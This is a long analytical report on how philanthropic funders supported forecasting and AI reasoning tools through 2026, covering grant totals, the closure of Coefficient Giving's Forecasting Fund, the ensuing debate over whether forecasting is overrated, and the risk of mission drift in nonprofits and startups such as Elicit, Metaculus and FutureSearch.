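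Suppose each of 25 projects has a 4% chance of becoming very valuable if it gets the money to continue. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or 64%. If half of the projects that would have succeeded can't find later funding, each one's chance falls to 2%, and the chance of at least one success falls to 40%. A funder could get back to 64% by making sure good projects don't run out of money, or by running a second fellowship of the same size, which would cost about $1.1 million in stipends on the middle estimate. Continuing to fund good projects is cheaper if the funder can tell by the end of twelve weeks which few deserve more. If it can't, it may have to support most of the 25 for another year, which would cost several times as much as a second cohort.

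## Philanthropic grants for forecasting and reasoning tools, to 2026

For years, Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to approach for turning a forecasting prototype into a lasting organization. It made its first forecasting grants in 2015, opened a separate forecasting program in 2024, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and closed the program four months later. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

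### From occasional grants to a program

The early grants were mostly small. Open Philanthropy gave Philip Tetlock $500,000 for his research and paid Good Judgment $75,500 to publish and track forecasts about COVID-19. It also paid Metaculus $100,000 for work on the future of machine learning. The staff who handled these grants mainly worked on AI governance. In September 2021 they granted almost $8 million to the University of Maryland laboratory that went on to run the INFER forecasting platform.

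Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting now had its own team of two full-time employees. The team wanted to improve high-stakes decisions, either by getting decision-makers to use forecasts or by producing forecasts on questions that could change what they did. Tereick wrote that the team didn't yet know which type of project was most promising and would probably try several.

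One commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program Forecasting* thought most of Open Philanthropy's past forecasting grants had done much less good per dollar than its AI safety grants, and agreed with people who said effective altruists overrate forecasting. The commenter was most enthusiastic about forecasting grants closely tied to AI.

### Where about $40 million went

Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* lists ten grants totaling $28.3 million from March 2021 to February 2025. Other pages about the funder's grants describe nine more, totaling $11.6 million. The table groups all 19 by recipient.

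| Recipient | Main purposes | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) | Research, general support, panel of AI experts | 5 | $17.62 million |
| University of Maryland laboratory and RAND | Forecasting platforms for policy work | 2 | $11.39 million |
| Metaculus | Platform development, tournaments | 4 | $8.88 million |
| Eight smaller entries | Tetlock's university research, software, COVID-19 forecasts and others | 8 | $2.06 million |
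| All | | 19 | $39.95 million |

The first three rows account for 95% of the money. FRI's two largest entries each cover two grants spread over three years. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million from December 2022 for a new forecasting platform and tests of different techniques. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.08 million in February 2025, or about $3.4 million a year, which should last until early 2028.

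A secondary estimate credits the funder with more than 30 forecasting grants worth about $50 million. The 19 entries above total about $40 million, but the list is incomplete. Open Philanthropy says it has also supported Mantic, and Gooen names it as a funder of QURI, but neither is listed. A participant in the 2026 dispute over forecasting put the fund's grants for 2025 alone at $15.9 million, while the entries known to be from that year total $10.4 million. Adding the difference brings the total to about $45 million, so the $50 million figure is plausible but unconfirmed.

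Very little of this money was earmarked for AI forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant for contests between LLMs and people, and its *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes a $100,000 grant for an LLM benchmark. Both grants came from Open Philanthropy's AI program. According to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, FutureSearch received $356,000 in May 2025 to automate the writing of forecasting questions and make the results freely available. The three grants total just under $1 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also spent some of its general support on AI, so the true figure is higher.

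It is hard to judge what the platform grants bought. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a $3.4 million gift in August 2024 for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, to spend at his discretion. He put it into a forecasting platform for RAND's own work. RAND's public platform, which took over INFER's role, has since closed with 409 questions in its archive. If both platform grants went entirely to those questions, each question cost about $28,000. That is an upper limit, because the money also had to cover the software and the work of bringing forecasts to analysts. Still, the cost would be easier to defend if RAND could point to a few decisions that the answers had changed.

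### Other funders, and a collapse

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took an interest in this field in 2022, but FTX went bankrupt that November. Nuño Sempere, then at QURI, says the work he did for FTX's foundation was wasted as a result. Gooen lists the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and several independent donors among QURI's other funders.

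The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives money, chooses grants with an algorithm called the S-Process. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. When several funders want to support a project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder has $12 million to give, another has $4 million, and both want to support a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. An unusual project can get money if one evaluator whom a funder trusts ranks it high, even if the other evaluators rank it low. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, applicants with forecasting projects mostly had to convince one small team.

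### The call for AI forecasting and reasoning projects

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making, with separate tracks for forecasting and sound reasoning. It planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. If grants averaged $550,000, that would pay for roughly 15 to 18 projects. The call was a large expansion of its support for AI tools.

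The forecasting track was for judgmental forecasts, which cover events whose probability can't be calculated from large datasets, such as a nuclear war. Coefficient Giving wanted some AI forecasters that give a probability and others that produce a full causal model. It also wanted tools that help people or AI systems build such models, and named QURI's Squiggle AI as an existing example. It suggested another tool that would let a user describe a possible future, then propose events and decisions that might lead there. This tool might also run the scenario as a war game, though Coefficient Giving doubted that current AI could play one coherently in real time.

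Coefficient Giving also asked for tools that break vague questions into measurable ones. An official might want to know the overall effect of requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A tool might break that into how many suppliers will comply within a year, how many dangerous test orders will get through, and how long ordinary researchers will have to wait. Forecasters could answer all of these questions, but someone would still have to notice what the questions leave out, as in Ought's film-review experiments.

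Coefficient Giving's track on sound reasoning started from a guess that AI companies, left to themselves, would stop their models from inventing court cases, because customers would notice, but would leave subtler errors that don't hurt sales. The clearest example is flattery, which pleases users in small doses.

Part of the remedy was research. Applicants could test whether rewording a question shifts a model's answer towards one political side, whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, or whether its probabilities are consistent (a flood and a power cut together can't be more likely than the flood alone). They could also run experiments on whether people are better informed after talking to a model. Coefficient Giving preferred projects that would publish their results on an accessible site and keep adding new models, hoping that developers would compete for good scores.

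Coefficient Giving also wanted tools for readers and debaters. A fact tracer would follow a common belief back through its sources to the first mention. An argument analyser would separate a text's premises from its conclusions and look for mistakes. A "disagree-and-bet operationalizer" would read a debate and suggest bets that the two sides could make. If one columnist thinks a tariff will ruin carmakers and another thinks it will save them, the tool might propose a bet on how many people the industry will employ in two years. It was much less sure about this track, and expected to make more grants for forecasting.

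### Who could win a grant

The team would judge each proposal mainly on how likely it was to succeed and how much success would improve high-stakes decisions. Evidence of likely success included a realistic budget, experience in machine learning or forecasting, and a record of building products that many people use. Applicants didn't need academic credentials. To show potential impact, they had to explain how their approach differed from existing ones. Experience working with decision-makers, or evidence that decision-makers wanted the tool, also helped.

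Asking for evidence of demand was sensible after IARPA's experience, but that evidence was only one of several things that would strengthen an application, so a team could apparently win a grant with a good technical plan and no committed user.

Coefficient Giving was most interested in decisions about global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biotechnology, though it expected only a minority of projects to deal with them directly. It preferred nonprofits and set a higher bar for companies and individuals, which was awkward because startups and hobbyists have built many of the best AI forecasters. It capped university overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs.

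Coefficient Giving also responded to the concern that such grants might speed up AI development by producing useful training data or giving developers another benchmark to aim at. It said the sums were modest and the projects would apply existing models rather than improve the underlying technology. It expected the tools to make models more transparent and better calibrated, and said it had scoped the call to avoid encouraging deceptive or agentic abilities.

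The point about scale is convincing, because AI companies could easily pay for this work themselves if they thought it would give them an advantage. The point about applications is weaker, because Coefficient Giving asked for large sets of forecasting questions to train AI on, and a model that predicts the results of actions more accurately will probably also plan better. It's hard to fund better judgment in AI without also making it somewhat more capable. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether people get to use the better judgment before the extra capability causes problems.

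### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving accepted applications until 6 February 2026. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The page for the call lists no awards, so outsiders can't tell how many applicants received money or whether the total came near $8 million.

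The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It doesn't appear to have published a reason for the closure.

A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the Forecasting Fund's closure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated 12 March, reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, up over 50%, and that nearly every fund had a bigger budget for 2026. The letter doesn't mention the Forecasting Fund. By the participant's figure of $15.9 million, the fund accounted for less than 2% of the year's giving, so closing it saved little.

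Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to the letter. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted recent progress more accurately than he had, and that grantmakers' time was scarce. A two-person team that had to investigate dozens of small software projects may have looked like a poor use of that time. In 2025, Coefficient Giving had also broken up another small team that worked across its catastrophic-risk programs, partly because those programs' staff knew their own areas better. The same reasoning could apply to forecasting, but this is speculation.

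Coefficient Giving had predicted in the call that AI might match superforecasters before 2030. Unfortunately for AI forecasting, the first good evidence of this arrived within months of the closure. That made further grants for accuracy less necessary, but the call's other projects, on better questions and explanations, became more useful because they could now build on cheap and accurate forecasts.

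### The dispute over funding forecasting

Soon after the fund closed, a trader who had led Manifold's rankings for about a year posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the EA Forum. He had also made a five-figure sum on the real-money exchange Polymarket. He argued that people should not think forecasting is useful, while noting that he would gain status if they did.

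His main complaint was that people start with forecasts and ask how they could improve decisions, when they should start with a decision that is going badly and ask what would help. He estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He wrote that funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes have to stop when the successes don't come. Other charities could point to hens freed from cages or about 200,000 people saved from malaria, he argued, but he knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that mattered.

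He also cited the growth of commercial markets as evidence against the field. By his figures, people trade about $500 billion a year on prediction markets, mostly on questions such as basketball players' statistics or the price of Bitcoin in the next five minutes. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, people would be hiring teams of forecasters or subsidizing markets on important questions. Donors instead kept paying for platforms and tools, he thought, because forecasting had become part of their culture, an enjoyable game that feels like work.

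The $100 million figure is hard to confirm. It is about twice the highest estimate of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants, so the rest would have to come from other funders and from investments in companies such as Manifold. The argument about commercial markets is also weaker than it appears, because gamblers choose those questions, and their choices reveal little about whether a health department would benefit from a forecast about its own policy. But his central point doesn't depend on either figure, and nothing in the platforms' own reviews refutes it.

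Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of FRI, replied in a long comment that he later reposted as *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He acknowledged his obvious interest and agreed with many of the concerns, but he believed forecasting research had informed some very important decisions. He said FRI couldn't make most of the evidence public and had shown its case studies to funders in confidence. He pointed to citations of FRI's work as evidence available to outsiders.

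Rosenberg's best argument was that people already choose careers and spend large sums based on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, so somebody should check whose forecasts are accurate. Governments may soon spend billions of dollars responding to AI's effects on jobs, and economists and AI researchers disagree sharply about how large those effects will be. If FRI records what each group predicts now, officials will later be able to see whom to trust. He thought people should compare this work with think tanks and public data projects, whose influence is also hard to measure, rather than with malaria nets. He was still uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact.

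The confidential evidence may well be good, but outsiders can't assess it. Coefficient Giving, FRI's main funder, was best placed to do so, and its decision is ambiguous because it closed the fund but kept making the forecasting grants it considered most important.

One critic argued that Rosenberg's reply would be mostly empty without the arguments about AI, so forecasting is part of AI safety and should compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg broadly accepted the comparison, since most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research. Coefficient Giving's new arrangement has much the same effect, because forecasting proposals now go to funds with other priorities, which leaves little room for a tool that would help a housing department or a hospital.

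If the $15.9 million for 2025 did nothing except help Coefficient Giving spend its $157 million on technical AI safety, it would have to make that spending about 10% more valuable to pay for itself, which seems like a lot. If the same research also guided other funders and governments, and so informed $1.57 billion of spending, a 1% improvement would be enough. The two sides disagree largely about how much spending the forecasts inform and how much they change it, and neither side has measured these.

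An economist who runs a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies addressed this question. She was confident that organizations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, but thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with the forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year. The original poster distrusted arguments that multiply a tiny number by a huge one. The economist replied that she meant a share of actual spending, which people could track. An organization could record when it used a forecast to set a budget and what it would otherwise have done, which would be better evidence than anything either side produced in the thread.

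Others defended forecasting for its side effects. A lawyer said he would never have got work with the research group Epoch AI without his record on Metaculus, which suggests that the platforms help find talented people. Someone else had spent much time in three offices and had seen prediction markets change which projects colleagues chose in two of them. These are real benefits, but a funder could probably get them for less than tens of millions of dollars.

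The most useful reply criticized the grantmakers rather than forecasting itself. It argued that funders had paid for work on accuracy, platforms and benchmarks because such projects produce clear results, and had neglected the harder job of getting forecasts used. Leaders could agree in advance how they would respond to a forecast. A health agency, for example, might commit to ordering extra vaccine if the forecast chance of an outbreak passes 30%, so that ignoring the forecast would mean openly breaking a rule. Researchers could also study the few organizations that do use forecasts to learn what makes them different. The grant record mostly supports this criticism, although the Maryland and RAND platforms were meant for officials.

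### Who pays in December 2026

Coefficient Giving probably remains the largest source of these grants, even without a dedicated fund. A Manifold trader who wanted the grants to stop still expected it to make at least $5 million of them in both 2026 and 2027. Coefficient Giving's rolling call for programs and events funds activities such as fellowships, courses and conferences, so it can support training for builders but not the upkeep of software. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Foundation and the Cosmos Institute are the most obvious alternatives for work on public reasoning and on tools for high-stakes decisions.

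The Long-Term Future Fund has also announced that it is closing. Its managers thought their other work was more valuable. They also found that many of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the fund. Tool builders often apply as individuals or small companies, so losing a fund that would consider them matters more in this field than in those with established charities.

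Two newer funds will share its remaining money. The old managers will supervise the granting of up to three-quarters of it, mainly through Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process and accepts applications from individuals and companies. Lightcone Commons expects to hold a round about every three months and to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. The rest will help start the fund described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which concentrates on AI safety and governance but counts forecasting as a supporting field.

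Neither fund reserves money for reasoning tools. If such tools won 5% of a $20 million round at Lightcone Commons, they would get $1 million, or $4 million over a year of similar rounds. The yearly total would be half the minimum that Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its call. The 5% share is a generous guess, because the tools would compete with every other idea for making AI safe.

Many people in the field hope that employees of AI companies will use their new wealth to fill the gap. The Transformative AI Fund's staff are betting that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of giving. So far this is mostly anticipation. The clearest example of money from an AI company is the $1 million that OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, committed in 2023 to experiments in public input. Neither the foundation nor any group of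 AI company employees appears to have announced a comparable program for forecasting or reasoning tools since then.

In June 2026, Gooen said that he hadn't yet seen money from Anthropic's employees change the situation. He advised anyone planning an incubator for such tools to understand the funding climate very well first, because it is easy to create a group of organizations that then can't find further funding.

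## Nonprofit or company, and the risk of mission drift

Builders who don't want to depend on a few grantmakers can sell their software instead. A grant can pay for something nobody will buy, such as a public record of politicians' honesty, but the money can stop within a year for reasons unrelated to the work, as happened when Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund. Sales and investment can support a much larger team. Elicit has raised $31 million, while QURI had trouble raising a small fraction of that. Revenue is also evidence that people want the product. But paying customers tend to decide which features come first, and they may not be the people the organization set out to help. Mission drift happens when these customers' wishes gradually replace the founding purpose.

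Some organizations combine earned revenue with donations. Mox, the San Francisco workspace, expected about $1.4 million in revenue and $1.5 million in costs in 2026, according to Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026). Memberships and private offices would bring in about 70% of the revenue. Mox wants to keep choosing its office tenants for their work rather than the rent they can pay, and donations allow it to turn away some income to do so.

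### What a public benefit charter requires

Elicit and Metaculus are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form meant to protect a company's purpose from its investors. Many American startups incorporate in Delaware, which has allowed PBCs since 2013. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors can therefore turn down a profitable contract because it would harm the company's purpose, without having to argue that refusing will eventually make shareholders richer.

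The law does much less to make directors use that freedom. It doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. A court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so users, volunteer forecasters and past donors can't. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company has to report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter requires it. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has usually been enough to remove the public benefit purpose. A charity's assets are better protected, because a state attorney general can go to court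 to keep them in charitable use.

A broad purpose rules out very little of what a PBC might do. Suppose a PBC exists to help people answer hard questions and has one engineering team. A drug company offers $3 million a year for a private version of the software, and public health researchers can pay $200,000 for a better search. The directors can choose the drug company and truthfully say that its scientists have hard questions too. Ought's board described the mission it shares with Elicit in similarly broad terms, as using progress in machine learning to help people "arrive at good answers to challenging questions", which nearly any research product does.

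Ought would be the most obvious shareholder to object if Elicit abandoned this mission. But Ought hasn't said whether it holds 2% of the company, and it planned to do very little for several years.

### Surplus and the case for companies

The people behind Surplus, an incubator that Manifund and Mox started in 2026, think builders should usually choose a company. Their published plans changed before the launch. An early draft of the website named Lightcone as Manifund's partner and split the program between Mox and Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Austin Chen, who runs Surplus, had also talked about paying $100,000 for 10% of a company, but worried that experienced founders would find this embarrassing. The final website offers $100,000 for about 5%, which doubles the valuation. It lists a program from 27 July to 16 October, with two weeks for choosing ideas and cofounders and ten weeks for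 building.

Surplus wanted about ten founders. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 438* compared it to Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup program, whose small early groups Chen hoped to copy. By 8 July he had raised $1.5 million, interviewed 20 founders and begun sending acceptances, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Ten companies at $100,000 each would use $1 million of that, or less if some founders teamed up.

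Neither Manifund nor Mox appears to have published a list of the companies or an account of Demo Day, when the founders were due to pitch to investors and charitable funders. Even a successful Demo Day would mostly show that investors liked the companies after ten weeks. It will take a few years to learn whether the companies last and their products help people reason better.

The incubator can recover its investments without backing a very large company. If later investors dilute its stakes to 4%, a single sale at $25 million would return the full $1 million. A founder who then raises ordinary venture capital will face higher expectations. The investors who bought into Elicit at a $100 million valuation need it to be worth $300 million to triple their money, ignoring dilution. Those expectations, more than the incubator's own terms, are likely to push a company towards its richest customers.

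Chen's first argument for companies is that they get more feedback. A company has to make something people will pay for, while a research nonprofit can run for years without learning whether anyone values its work. In a recorded conversation with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, Chen praised EA Global, a conference series for effective altruists, for starting to charge for tickets, because sales give some measure of how much people value the event.

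QURI's experience supports him. QURI paid for most people's use of Squiggle AI, and few outsiders tried it before its announcement. Charging users might have revealed the weak demand sooner. However, customers can like a tool enough to pay for it even if it doesn't improve their thinking. They may pay more for an assistant that agrees with them than for one that finds their mistakes, and in that case a company that follows its revenue closely will learn to build the assistant that agrees.

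His second argument is that companies can attract talented people with shares, which nonprofits can't offer and which can make founders and early employees rich if the company succeeds. This is a good argument for companies in general, but Surplus still has to compete for those people. Chen expected recruiting from the startup world to be harder, partly because Y Combinator is better known and offers more money. He also thought Y Combinator's groups had grown too large to attract the best founders, and hoped some of them would prefer a small program.

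Shares also settle who deserves credit. If a project succeeds, its early backers get paid in proportion to what they put in, and no committee has to decide who contributed most. Austin Chen called equity "a beautiful mechanism for value alignment and credit allocation" in his announcement. This works well when a company's price reflects the good it does, but the price often doesn't. Habryka pointed out that organizations can very rarely capture the full value they provide. He had helped run AI 2027, a website with a widely read scenario about AI. It earned nothing, though he thought the film rights might bring in $100,000.

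Chen suggested that 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, could charge employers for each person it places. Habryka saw a conflict of interest, because the charity exists to tell people which job would do the most good, and that job may not come with the largest fee. Chen agreed that such a service could end up sending everyone to the big AI companies, since those jobs pay best, but he still thought an organization had to capture some of the value it provides. The charity could drift this way without anyone deciding to abandon the mission, because each placement would look reasonable by itself and the change would only be noticeable after looking at where a few hundred people had gone.

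The last argument depends on donations that charities haven't yet received. Surplus expects employees of Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation to give very large sums to charities, which can then buy software from companies or invest in them. Its announcement describes "a $100B market waiting to be constructed". In the conversation, Chen repeated a guess he had heard that donations would total about $100 million in 2026 and $10 billion in 2027, and Habryka found that plausible. If charities received $10 billion a year and spent 2% of it on software, companies would share $200 million a year. That could support many small firms, but it is far less than $100 billion.

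Selling to charities would also weaken the feedback that Chen values. A charity that buys a forecasting tool spends its donors' money, and its staff may renew the subscription because the budget allows it. Whether a charity will pay is still a better test than none, since it could spend the money on something else.

One reader of the announcement noted that about half of the organizations it named as models were nonprofits or charitable projects inside companies, and asked how such ideas could make a profit. The objection applies mostly to public websites and to infrastructure for the effective altruist and AI safety communities, which are two of the incubator's three categories. Chen told Habryka that public communication was the hardest of the three to make money from. Most of the examples in the third category, AI for epistemics and coordination, come from companies, including Elicit,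 Mantic and FutureSearch. But X doesn't sell Community Notes, which is also on the list. It pays for them with money from its other business, and a new startup has no other business to draw on.

### Why Guesstimate and Squiggle didn't become a company

When Gooen stopped developing QURI's tools in June 2026, the commenter who had offered to take over the organization asked why the for-profit route hadn't worked. Gooen said that the market was small and that reaching a large one would probably have meant changing the product, though he wasn't sure which version might succeed. He thought Squiggle had many strengths but doubted they were enough to support a large company, especially as LLMs improved.

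He also expected that focusing on sales would hurt his work for altruistic researchers, and he was much more motivated to win over nonprofits than to negotiate standard contracts with big firms. He might have considered the company more promising if it had looked easy to build and he had found cofounders to handle the business side.

Gooen seems to have been right about the change of product, because most of Guesstimate's users already came from small companies that wanted to estimate costs. A startup would have had good reason to add budgeting features for them, but little reason to build a language in which a researcher can model the value of preventing a pandemic. Causal, which sells a modelling tool that accepts ranges, shows that businesses will pay for this kind of software, but not that they will pay for the parts Gooen cared about.

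Staying nonprofit helped QURI keep its purpose but did not help it grow. Its main tools are still free and online, whereas a startup that ran out of money would probably have shut them down. But a company might have reached far more people, including some altruistic researchers, before it changed direction. Surplus offers the help with selling and the possible cofounders that Gooen lacked, so someone with a similar idea in 2026 could reasonably start a company instead.

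### Have Elicit, Metaculus and FutureSearch drifted?

People often mistake a change of customers for mission drift. A fairer test is to compare what the organization said it was for with who pays it now and what it has released most recently. If a company's product still does what the founders intended, but for fewer kinds of people, its market has narrowed. The company has abandoned its purpose if the product no longer does this even for its current customers.

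The table applies the test to Elicit, Metaculus and FutureSearch. For FutureSearch, co-founder Dan Schwarz's hopes for better decision-making stand in for a charter.

| Organization | Stated purpose | Who pays | Recent products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Good answers to hard questions, reached in steps people can check | Academics, companies, venture investors | PRISMA 2020 reviews, Research Agent, Routines |
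| Metaculus | Free public forecasts that inform decisions for the public good | Charitable funders, clients with tournaments or private sites | Autocast, AI forecasts on every question, FutureEval |
| FutureSearch | Better decisions through cheap forecasts | Website customers; a grant for question writing; gains from its own trading | AI forecasts for sale to anyone, including conditional ones |

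Elicit has a narrower market than Ought had in mind. Ought wanted to help with open-ended questions of every kind and planned to give particular attention to AI safety researchers. Elicit now follows the reporting standard for systematic reviews, and the benchmark it made for Research Agent consists of drug development decisions. Both suit medical researchers and the companies that employ them. Elicit would describe this as progress towards its purpose, since it argued in 2025 that many kinds of institutions needed better decision-making tools.

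That account is plausible, but a drug company choosing which compound to test isn't the clearest example of an institution coping with AI. Elicit could answer the question by publishing what share of its revenue comes from each industry, or how many government agencies and safety researchers use it.

The other half of Ought's purpose, checkable steps, is more at risk. Elicit hasn't abandoned this, since it still shows quotations beside the data it extracts and lets users overrule its screening decisions. Research Agent will be the test, because customers who want a finished report may not care how the software produced it, and Elicit could lose sales if it slowed the product down to make every step visible. If a later version dropped the quotations because few people clicked on them, Elicit would be abandoning this part of its purpose, even if every customer was happy.

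Metaculus has changed its methods more than its purpose. It began as a site where people forecast together, and it now offers an AI forecast on every question. It says it wants to give everyone free access to forecasts, and a free AI forecast serves that purpose as well as one from a crowd. Volunteers who came to forecast together may disagree. Drift would be more worrying if Metaculus's best forecasts were available only on clients' private sites.

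FutureSearch also bets on its own forecasts, which doesn't require any customers. Its stake on the exchange Kalshi had gained about $6,000 by September 2026, roughly what it would earn from 750 forecasts at $8 each. The sum is small, and trading gives outsiders another way to check the company's accuracy. But a trader profits from information that the market price doesn't yet reflect, so publishing a good forecast before placing the bet would cost FutureSearch money. If trading came to earn much more than the website, the company would have a reason to keep its best forecasts private, and Schwarz's hope of improving other people's decisions would depend on the forecasts that weren't worth betting on.

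On this evidence, none of the three has abandoned its purpose. But the evidence is weak because it relies on what the organizations choose to announce. Drift would probably show first in the projects a company cancelled because no customer wanted them, and product announcements don't cover those.

### Drift towards what funders like

A nonprofit can also drift if a few funders supply most of its money. Habryka gave the example of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grant process he helped build. The fund makes quick advance payments, called speculation grants, between its yearly rounds. He said that in 2026 it suddenly blocked these payments to all advocacy organizations, including about 25 that had been expecting money, and guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He also said that the fund permanently excludes any applicant that does anything resembling advocacy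 of violence, and that even a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence would count.

A funder has good reasons not to pay for calls to violence, but under a broad rule with a permanent penalty, a group that can't survive without the fund will avoid anything close to what the rule forbids. It may drop a legitimate campaign or essay that nobody would have objected to, and its purpose then shrinks without any instruction from the funder. Habryka was planning a competing grants platform when he said this, and the published transcript carries a warning that AI edits sometimes distort what the speakers meant. Chen viewed the fund more favorably in one respect, because it gives unrestricted grants, which let the recipient decide how to spend the money.

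Restricted grants help keep a project from drifting away from its original purpose, but they also make it more likely to drift away from what its users need. The Manifund agreement for the Seer project prohibits the recipient from spending the money on something more profitable or more fun. But if the first users turn out to need a different tool, the recipient has to ask permission to build it, whereas a company could change course the next day.

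Builders of forecasting tools have a more ordinary reason to drift, because most of the large grants now come from people whose first concern is AI. A team that wants to help housing departments can improve its chances by presenting its tool as a way to forecast AI's effects on construction jobs, and after two or three such grants it may have become an AI forecasting team. Metaculus's contests between LLMs and people fit this pattern, since Open Philanthropy's AI program paid for some of them. But a forecasting platform would have an obvious reason to run such contests anyway as AI improves, so the grant doesn't prove that the funder changed Metaculus's direction. Listing funders alongside customers makes the drift test apply to nonprofits as well as companies.

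### Remedies

A nonprofit can keep shares in the company that takes over its work, as Ought did with Elicit. Manifund, also a nonprofit, plans something similar with Surplus. Chen explained that Manifund holds such investments on behalf of the donors who funded them. If a company is sold at a profit, the donors can direct the proceeds to other charitable projects or investments.

This recovers money for charity but does little to prevent drift. If Elicit became very profitable by serving only drug companies, Ought's stake would be worth more, so Ought would benefit from the change it should resist. A stake protects the purpose only if it comes with power, such as a board seat or a veto over changes to the charter. Ought hasn't said that it has either. A SAFE gives its holder even less power at first, because the holder isn't a shareholder until it converts and normally has no vote. After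 conversion, a stake of 4% or 5% would be enough for its holder to sue over a PBC's purpose in Delaware. But Surplus doesn't require its companies to be PBCs, and Chen was also content with ordinary corporations.

If a company changes an open-source product for the worse, someone else can copy the old version and continue it, and the threat of this may deter the company from making such changes. Anyone can run their own copy of Talk to the City, for example. Polis, which passed from a startup to a nonprofit, shows that a tool can outlast its first business.

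In *Good tech needs more runway* (2025), Mozilla Foundation promised $1 million to ten projects on AI and democracy, as part of an incubator meant to help technology with a public purpose get from a prototype to a lasting product. Vota reports that applicants had to have some open-source code already or a clear plan to release some during the grant. A company could meet this requirement by publishing a minor component and keeping the important parts to itself.

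Open code also can't replace the people who maintain it. Nobody updated the shared code from OpenAI's democratic inputs program for most of 2024. A new owner of a tool that runs on LLMs would also have to pay for computing and attract users. The code is a useful backup, but probably a small part of what makes such a tool valuable.

Retroactive funding tries to fix the incentive directly. A funder promises to pay for good results after they appear, so a project can attract investors even if it has no customers. Manifund has tried a version called impact certificates, in which investors buy a share of the credit for a charitable project, hoping to sell it to a funder later at a higher price. Suppose a foundation promises $300,000 for a tool that measurably helps readers reject false claims. An investor who thinks a team has a one-in-three chance of building it could pay the team $100,000 today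 and break even on average. The team would then have a financial reason to help readers instead of flattering them.

The investor has to believe that the foundation will still exist in two years, still care about false claims, and judge the results fairly. That is hard to count on in a field where two funds closed in 2026. Small promises may not attract investors. The commenter who wanted to take over QURI thought that a large retroactive fund might need at least $10 million to work. After its experiments with certificates, Manifund now expects funding to come mostly through ordinary shares, with "maybe a light sprinkling" of retroactive payments, prizes or advance purchase commitments for work that benefits everyone.

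An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. In 2009 donors launched a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. A much smaller one could work for forecasts. If ten health departments each promised to buy 200 forecasts a year at $50, provided the forecasts had better Brier scores than their own staff's, a company would have $100,000 a year in sales to the customers people in the field say they want to serve. The departments would also have to decide in advance which questions they cared about, which might make them more likely to read the answers.

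Advance commitments address the cause of drift by turning the intended users into paying customers. They suit forecasting best, because forecasts can be scored against what happens. A buyer would find it much harder to write a standard for a tool that improves debate or judges a politician's honesty. Surplus mentions advance commitments only as a possibility, and nobody appears to have made one for a tool in this field.
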